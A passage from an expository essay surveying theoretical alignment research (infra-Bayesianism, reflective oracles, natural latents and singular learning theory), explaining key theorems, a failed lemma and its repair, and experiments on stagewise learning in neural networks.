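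The theory is also hard to learn. adamShimi, who wrote a guide to it, describes the original posts as very dense and full of advanced mathematics. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* is a gentler introduction, which Kosoy and Appel now recommend over their own. Few people have the background to check or extend the results.

### Agents that model their equals

Another response to the obstacle is to make the list of hypotheses large enough to include the truth. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, but AIXI itself isn't computable, so a world that contains a second AIXI isn't on the first one's list.

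Game theorists had run into this problem earlier. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players of a repeated game eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The theorem requires each player to give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. The others are also working out their best strategies, so the challenge is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

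Small classes are easy to find. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose every player cooperates until some chosen round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. A player who believes this will do best by defecting just before the other is likely to, which is another strategy of the same kind. But a class that contains every computable strategy leads to a paradox, because if players could always predict each other, a program could predict its own output and do the opposite.

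Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, found a way around this. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a program, which may itself consult the oracle, gives a certain output with probability above p. If the true probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where a random answer is allowed. The self-referential statement that a logical inductor prices at about 50 cents has the same kind of solution.

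*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses these oracles to build agents like AIXI that can model one another. According to Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), such an agent has a grain of truth even among "other Bayesian agents of equal power".

The 2016 work showed convergence for players who don't know the rules of the game. It asserted that the oracles would also satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions for known games, but did not construct the class of strategies those conditions require. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs one. The class contains every computable strategy and the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the class. In a known repeated game with computable payoffs, Bayesian players who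 hold such beliefs end up close to a Nash equilibrium. In the coin-matching game, if they care little about the future, they come to show each side about half the time without being told to randomize.

If the players don't know the game, they need to explore more than a pure Bayesian would, since a Bayesian may decide that exploring is too dangerous. Wyeth and colleagues use Thompson sampling, in which each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that each player is close to its best response approaches 1.

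These theorems seem to conflict with earlier proofs that such learning is impossible. In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that when small random amounts are added to the payoffs, players almost never find two actions exactly equal in value, so they don't randomize and they fail to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this because their class of games doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. The oracle also has some freedom in how it treats programs that never finish, which can make two actions exactly equal in value. The mathematics is sound, but it is hard to see what in a real machine would make the values equal in this way.

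Another problem is that all the players must use the same oracle, and many exist. Kosoy objects that this amounts to having one central designer make the agents compatible. Wyeth and colleagues agree that the assumption is hard to justify in general, but find it more plausible for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is most natural for an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, since only one agent then has to use the oracle. They prove that such a self-predicting version of AIXI can have consistent beliefs about itself.

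Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. This makes computation a weaker objection than it first appears. But nobody can tell when the guesses have settled, so the result gives no running time.

### How the two extensions compare

| Question | Infra-Bayesianism | AIXI with reflective oracles |
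|---|---|---|
| Source proof understood | yes | yes |
| Critical step named | yes, realizability | yes, mutual prediction |
| Results already checked | recovers the classical rate for linear bandits | yes, after a correction in 2025 |
| New results from repairs | bounds for partly unpredictable worlds, problems with predictors | learning in unknown games, self-prediction |
| Problem came first | yes for regret, less clearly for physicalism | yes, since 1993 |
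| Bridge to AI systems | none yet | none yet |

Reflective oracles solve the older and more precisely defined problem. The solution is elegant, but it gives every agent a shared device that no real agent has. Infra-Bayesianism needs no coordination between agents and gives rates of learning, so it is more promising for machines that have to act in a world they can't fully model, but its guarantees are weaker. Both theories lead to winning half the time in the coin-matching game, but in other games an agent may be able to earn far more than it can guarantee.

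The rates also make infra-Bayesianism easier to test. The theory implies that learning an inequality constraint can be much harder than learning an equation, and that the difference grows with the number of dimensions. Researchers could train neural networks on both kinds of task, with part of the environment controlled by an adversary. If the networks learned both kinds about equally fast on realistic tasks, the theory's division between easy and hard problems would be a poor guide to what they can learn. The convergence theorems for reflective oracles don't limit how long convergence takes, so no finite experiment could count against them in this way.

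## Statistical theorems used where their conditions hold only approximately

Many theorems in statistics have conditions that real data never quite meet, such as perfect independence between two measurements or infinitely many observations. People use these theorems anyway, in the hope that when a condition almost holds, the conclusion almost holds too. Two alignment research programs depend on this hope. Work on natural latents starts from a theorem about when two minds must share a concept. Singular learning theory starts from a theorem about Bayesian learning with unlimited data, and researchers apply it to neural networks, which are trained on limited data and don't learn by Bayesian updating.

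### When two minds must share a concept

Two models of the world can make identical predictions and have nothing in common internally, an issue that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. This is a problem for anyone who wants to give an AI system a goal about trees, because the system's model may contain nothing that corresponds to a tree. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be certain that a concept in its own model is also in another agent's model.

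They consider two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the parts with a latent variable, which is a variable that the agent infers but doesn't observe. Alice's variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once you know the variable, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
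- *Redundancy*: you can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

For example, suppose two strings of six random bits always match in their first three bits and are otherwise independent. Those three bits are a natural latent because either string determines them (redundancy) and the strings are independent given them (mediation). The first bit alone fails mediation because the strings still share two more bits, and the whole first string fails redundancy because the second string doesn't determine it.

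Suppose Bob uses some other variable that satisfies mediation. Once we know its value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so anything we calculate from X₁ is independent of anything we calculate from X₂. But we can calculate Alice's variable from either one, so it must be independent of itself, which is possible only if it can no longer vary. Bob's variable therefore determines Alice's.

Natural latents are also the only variables with this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his variable, because once he knows X₁ there is nothing left to learn about it. The guarantee covers this case only if X₁ determines Alice's variable. Bob could also use X₂, so X₂ must determine Alice's variable too. The redundancy condition is that X₁ and X₂ each determine her variable.

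The second half of the theorem depends on a strange version of Bob, who stores raw data instead of forming concepts, so a concept that every sensible agent shares could still fail the theorem's conditions. People also care about things that no single observation reveals, such as whether a friend is loyal, and these fail the redundancy condition.

The first half has a more practical limitation, which is that it shows only that some function turns Bob's variable into Alice's. If Bob is a neural network, that function may be too complicated for anyone to find. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents. The simple linear map that revealed the triangle of beliefs inside a transformer was found by experiment, and this theorem would not have guaranteed it.

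### From exact conditions to approximate ones

Interesting natural latents are usually approximate. For example, two distant samples from a container of gas give nearly the same temperature, and once you know the temperature, the molecules in one sample provide almost no information about those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most a bits and each redundancy condition by at most b bits, Bob's variable leaves at most a + 2b bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

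In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Every bias is equally likely at the start. The two batches are independent given the bias, so mediation holds exactly. The batches nearly always have the same majority unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. On average, seeing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

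The guarantee gets weaker as the number of parts grows. Treating 1,000 die rolls as two batches of 500 gives a much stronger guarantee than treating them as 1,000 separate parts. The theorem still requires Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, which no two real agents do.

### A lemma that failed

Wentworth and Lorell also use a weaker kind of natural latent. Suppose that a mirror fogs up below a certain temperature, and that you get goosebumps below the same temperature. Once you know that the mirror is foggy, you learn nothing more about the temperature by checking your skin, and vice versa. But you can't work out what the temperature is from either one. They call a variable like the temperature here a stochastic natural latent. If you can work out a variable from each part alone, they call it a deterministic natural latent. This example has one of those too,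 which is whether the temperature is below the threshold.

They conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, a deterministic one exists with errors that are not much larger. The conjecture matters because stochastic latents are easier to find in data, but deterministic ones give cleaner guarantees.

The theorem is fairly easy to prove when its conditions hold exactly. The possible values then fall into blocks. Each part of the system determines the block, and the parts are independent within a block. A stochastic latent can only add random noise to the block's label, so removing the noise leaves a deterministic latent.

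The approximate version took much longer. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof, and in August they published their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof relied on a lemma published the day before in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. Resampling means discarding the latent and drawing a new value for it using only one part of the system. In the example, this means picking a random temperature that fits the mirror's state. The new temperature depends only on the mirror, so one redundancy condition now holds perfectly. According to the lemma, if both original redundancy errors are at most ε, the other condition's new error is at most 9ε.

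The lemma measured errors with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average extra surprise of someone who predicts with the wrong probabilities. KL divergence is hard to work with because it doesn't behave like a distance, so two small errors can add up to a large one. Suppose three people give an event probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.01%. The divergence is 0.21 bits from the first to the second and 0.05 bits from the second to the third, but 0.86 bits from the first to the third.

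Wentworth and Lorell tried to avoid this by making all the errors very small. When two sets of probabilities are nearly equal, KL divergence is almost proportional to a squared distance, so ordinary geometry applies. But their method also shrank the probabilities. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 might become 0.0002 and 0.0004, which are very close together, but one is still twice the other. KL divergence depends on such ratios, so the approximation never becomes accurate.

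Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describe finding the flaw after about 20 hours of working through the proof. In their first counterexample, the new error was more than ten times the larger of the original errors, and later examples showed that this ratio can be arbitrarily large. Both pairs of researchers had seen counterexamples on their computers but at first blamed numerical error. In one of the later examples, some outcomes have a probability of about 10⁻⁹¹. Wentworth and Lorell soon thought it more than 80% likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

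### What counts as a small error

At the end of October 2025, Lorell proved a version of the lemma for a different measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of probabilities with the average of the two. The average is never less than half of either, so the ratios can't become extreme. The square root of the divergence is also a true distance. For the three people above, the distances are 0.18, 0.07 and 0.23, so going directly from the first to the third is shorter than going through the second. Lorell could therefore bound each step of the resampling separately and add the bounds. One redundancy error becomes zero, and each of the other errors is at most five times the sum of the original three.

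The two measures of error are zero in the same cases, so the exact theorem is the same for both and gives no reason to prefer either. An approximate version is a new theorem, and the measure of error is part of its statement. Moving from zero error to small error introduced outcomes that are extremely unlikely but not impossible, which the exact proof did not have to cover. The move had looked harmless, as the move from finite to infinite dimensions once did for invariant subspaces.

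The choice of measure also affects safety. KL divergence very heavily penalizes treating an event as nearly impossible when it isn't, while Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds one bit, however badly someone underestimates the probability of a disaster. It is risky to switch to Jensen–Shannon divergence just because the lemma is true under it, and Lorell was unsure whether they should.

The lemma's failure left the original conjecture open. Harwood and Gillen searched for counterexamples and found that the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They couldn't prove a limit but suggested that an automated theorem prover might prove one within a year or two.

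Seven months later, in August 2026, Lorell, working with language models, released a Lean proof that the conjecture holds under KL divergence. The proof allows the total error to grow by a factor of up to 1,771. Others soon reduced this to 96 and showed that the factor cannot be reduced below 1.948, slightly more than the searches had suggested.

The size of the factor matters. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each a single bit, and a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits. A factor of 2 would guarantee a deterministic latent with an error of at most 0.02 bits. A factor of 96 guarantees only an error of at most 0.96 bits, which is nearly worthless because a variable that never changes already has an error of at most 1 bit. So although the conjecture is true, researchers can't yet rely on it unless the errors are extremely small.

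### Why some solutions take up more room

A large neural network has enough parameters to memorize its training data, even if the labels are replaced with random ones. Many settings of the parameters therefore fit the training data perfectly but predict badly on new data. Classical statistics handles this by penalizing models for each parameter, but this penalty would rule out networks that work well in practice.

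The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for singular models, in which many parameter settings can give the same predictions. The theory replaces the number of parameters with a better measure of complexity.

Levine explains the measure with simple loss functions, which give the number that training is meant to reduce. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is a² + b², the only perfect setting is a = b = 0, and about 0.008% of all settings have a loss below 0.0001. If the loss is a²b², every setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect, and 5.6% of all settings have a loss below 0.0001.

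The learning coefficient, λ, describes how fast this share shrinks as the limit on the loss, ε, decreases. The share is proportional to ε raised to the power λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 makes the share 100 times smaller for a² + b², which has λ = 1, but only about seven times smaller for a²b², which has λ = 1/2. In a classical model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, but it can be much lower in a singular model.

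Watanabe's theorem concerns the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data, averaged over its parameter settings. For n examples, and leaving out smaller terms,

free energy ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss per example at the best setting. The same formula works for a small region of settings around one solution. A Bayesian learner gives each region a probability proportional to e raised to the power of minus its free energy. It therefore prefers solutions with a low loss and a low λ.

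When these two preferences conflict, the amount of data determines which solution is more probable. Suppose solution B's loss is 0.01 lower than solution A's, but its λ is 5 higher. B's lower loss raises the log odds of B over A by 0.01n, and its higher λ lowers them by 5 log n. These effects are equal when n/log n = 500, at about n = 4,170. The preference changes quite suddenly, since A is more than 20,000 times as probable as B with 3,000 examples, but B is more than 1,600 times as probable as A with 5,000.

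This gives a theory of learning in stages, in which the learner stays with a simple solution and then jumps to a more complex and accurate one. It matters for alignment because a network might behave one way through much of its training and then switch to a different strategy.

### Bayesian updating and gradient descent

Developers train networks by gradient descent, not Bayesian updating. Gradient descent starts from one random setting of the parameters and repeatedly changes it slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A Bayesian learner compares all settings at once, and can shift probability to a distant one without passing through the settings in between. Levine calls the relation between gradient descent and Bayesian updating a central open question.

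Without a theorem, researchers have looked for signs that gradient descent makes the same trade-off. They need to know λ for a trained network, but its exact value is rarely known. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists the kinds of model for which λ has been calculated, including deep linear networks (calculated in 2024), and adds a method that works for any polynomial loss with two parameters.

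For other networks, researchers estimate a local version of λ, which applies to any solution that small changes can't improve. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that this makes the theory more practical, because training seldom reaches the best possible solution. Researchers repeatedly make small random changes to the trained parameters, with a pull toward low loss, and measure the average rise in loss. They then multiply that rise by n/log n, where n is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, an average rise of 0.05 gives a λ of about 54. When the true value is unknown, it is hard to tell whether this process has run for long enough.

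In 2023 Chen and colleagues tested the theory on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. When such a network has to store several features in two dimensions, its solutions form regular polygons, with one corner for each feature it represents. The researchers found that Bayesian learning jumps between these polygons as the amount of data grows. Gradient descent passed through the same polygons and also moved from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss. The researchers proposed that each jump during training has a counterpart in Bayesian learning.

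Hoogland and colleagues found similar stages in a small two-layer language model. It first learned which words tend to follow one another, then common longer phrases, and later how to continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Carroll and colleagues trained transformers on a fixed list of line-fitting problems. The transformers first learned a general method for fitting any line, then replaced it with one specialized to the list. The theory can explain this, because the general method is simpler but has a slightly higher loss on the listed problems. According to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have also used refined versions of λ to follow how individual parts of a language model specialize.

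The most detailed test is in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) begins by extending Watanabe's theorem to this setting, replacing the loss with regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. The main difficulty is that the agent's behavior affects which data it sees. The paper corrects for this by reweighting past experience according to how likely the current agent would be to produce it. The extended theorem needs an extra condition, which holds if actions have predictable results and the network can represent a perfect strategy.

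They then trained a network with 15 convolutional layers to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In one setup, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and in a random place in the rest. There are only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

The mouse first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese when a route there allowed it. Finally it went straight to the cheese. Each change came with a sharp fall in regret and a sharp rise in the estimate of λ, as the theory predicts. In the first stage the estimate was 28.4 ± 5.7 across 25 runs with different random starting points. In the last stage the estimate fell slowly in every run while the behavior hardly changed. This also fits the theory, because a Bayesian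 learner prefers a lower λ when the regret is the same.

The first stage illustrates why this matters for safety. Someone who tested the mouse only with cheese in the corner would have seen it only ever move toward the cheese, and might have concluded that it was looking for cheese.

These experiments are evidence for the connection, but the prediction they test isn't very risky. A network that has learned more usually depends on more of its parameters, so disturbing them raises the loss more, and the estimate of λ would probably go up under many other theories too. Elliott and colleagues present their predictions as qualitative. A harder test would be to use the formula to predict when a jump will happen.

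### Does λ measure simplicity?

Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks predict well on new data. A low λ means that many parameter settings give nearly the same function. Whether that function is also simple in the ordinary sense depends on how the model turns its parameters into functions. One can design a model in which complicated functions have the lowest λ, and such a model would learn badly from small amounts of data.

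Skalse's example is a polynomial with 15 parameters. The constant term is one parameter, the coefficient of x is the product of two, and so on up to the coefficient of x⁴, which is the product of five. Skalse claims that this model is biased toward x⁴ over simpler functions. That seems wrong if the data cover a range of x. Each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ however many parameters are in its product, just as a²b² has the same λ as a². λ is therefore 5/2 for every function the model can learn.

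But the argument survives, because a better example is easy to construct. Let the coefficient of x⁴ be 1 + θ³, where θ is a parameter. The coefficient is 1 when θ = 0, and the loss near that point grows like θ⁶, so λ is 1/6. The coefficient is 0 when θ = −1, and the loss near that point grows like (θ + 1)², so λ is 1/2. The complexity penalty is therefore lower when the model includes x⁴ than when it leaves it out.

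Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, replied by separating two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can predict well at all, and Murfet thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering it. The second is why neural networks in particular predict well on the problems people give them. Murfet agreed that the theory doesn't answer this and that some people had concluded that it did. Skalse accepted this as an exact statement of the criticism. Skalse also thinks a low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real neural networks, and the two agreed that the theory could help explain sudden changes during training.

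Skalse and Murfet still differ about where to look for the answer. Skalse would study the map from parameters to functions directly, since simple functions seem to take up far more of a network's parameter space than complicated ones. Murfet thinks it is already progress to reduce the second question to why networks reach a low loss with a low λ. Foré replies in *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam* that Skalse's explanation could count as part of singular learning theory, which makes the disagreement look even smaller.

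Skalse accepts the step from Bayesian updating to gradient descent and thinks experiments show that the two are similar. A commenter disagreed, pointing out that networks trained to add numbers on a clock sometimes memorize the answers even when a general method is available. Skalse replied that a Bayesian learner also gives memorization some probability, so it should happen occasionally. Settling this would require comparing how often networks memorize with how often the theory predicts they should.

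### How much data is enough?

Watanabe's formula is exact only as n goes to infinity. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that the error can be enormous for large networks with realistic amounts of data, and that the theorem needs the singularity to be perfect. Suppose the loss is a²b² plus a trillionth of a² + b². Only a = b = 0 has zero loss, so λ is 1. But until n approaches a trillion, the extra term is too small to detect, and the learner behaves as if λ were 1/2, the value for the nearby singular model a²b². Using 1/2 is technically wrong but gives good predictions in this range, where the correct value is useless.

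This problem is less serious for the experiments than for the theorem, because the estimates use finite data and would reflect the useful value. One of the replies to Skalse makes a similar point about approximate singularities. But the problem still means that researchers are measuring something slightly different from the λ in Watanabe's theorem, and the theorem doesn't guarantee the conclusions they draw from their measurements.

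The theorem also assumes that new data come from the same source as the training data, but alignment researchers worry most about systems meeting situations unlike anything in their training. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) proposes to handle this case by connecting singular learning theory to algorithmic information theory, which includes Solomonoff induction, a method that needs neither unlimited data nor a fixed source.

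Bushnaq's earlier sketch, *Proof idea*, suggests that Bayesian learning on a transformer may be equivalent to Solomonoff induction restricted to programs that run within certain limits. The network's parameters would act as the program, and a function would count as simpler if more parameter settings could produce it. In the later post, Bushnaq derives a bound on a Bayesian learner's prediction errors that also holds when the source of the data changes. According to one comment on *Proof idea*, the standard way of extending such results from a list of programs to continuous parameters fails for singular models, so the proof needs singular learning theory for that step.

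The result is promising because it removes an assumption that is clearly false in deployment. But such limits apply to the total error over a sequence of predictions, so a learner could still make most of its mistakes just after the situation changes. They also cover a learner that keeps updating, while developers often stop training a network before releasing it.

### How the two programs do on the six questions

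| Question | Natural latents | Singular learning theory |
|---|---|---|
| Source proof understood | yes | yes |
| Critical step named | yes, small errors | yes, gradient descent |
| Results already checked | coin example, conjecture in Lean | Bayesian learning in small networks |
| New results from repairs | resampling under Jensen–Shannon divergence | reinforcement learning, limits for new situations |
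| Problem came first | yes | yes |
| Bridge to AI systems | none yet | partial, from measurements of λ |

Wentworth and Lorell knew that going from exact to approximate conditions was the hard part of their work on natural latents, and said so when they offered the bounty. They still made a mistake in their repair of that step. But they published the proof in enough detail for two outsiders to find the mistake within weeks, and recorded their own doubts in public as they checked, which is how a small field should work.

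Singular learning theory has the stronger connection to real systems, because researchers can estimate λ for an actual network. These measurements are a better argument for the program than the one Hoogland (2025) makes in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, which compares it to the science that made steam engines safer. If developers could use a rise in λ to detect that a model had changed its strategy, the measurements could be useful even before anyone proves a theorem about gradient descent. *Patterning* (2026) goes further by linking training data to the structures that form inside a network, which might eventually let developers choose data that favor a safer solution.

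Wentworth and Lorell point out that different neural networks seem to develop similar representations, as one would expect if natural latents are common. But networks with similar designs and training data might do this even if natural latents are rare. A direct test would start with two patches of an image and a feature that each patch reveals on its own, such as the color of a bicycle. Researchers would then check whether the patches are independent given the network's internal activity. If they aren't, the theorem doesn't apply to that network, even if its predictions are accurate.

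For singular learning theory, researchers could estimate the loss and learning coefficient (λ) of two solutions, calculate the amount of data at which a network should switch from one to the other, and train many networks on different amounts of data. If the switches happened at amounts unrelated to the calculated one, that would be strong evidence that gradient descent isn't making the Bayesian trade-off, even if λ still rose at every switch.
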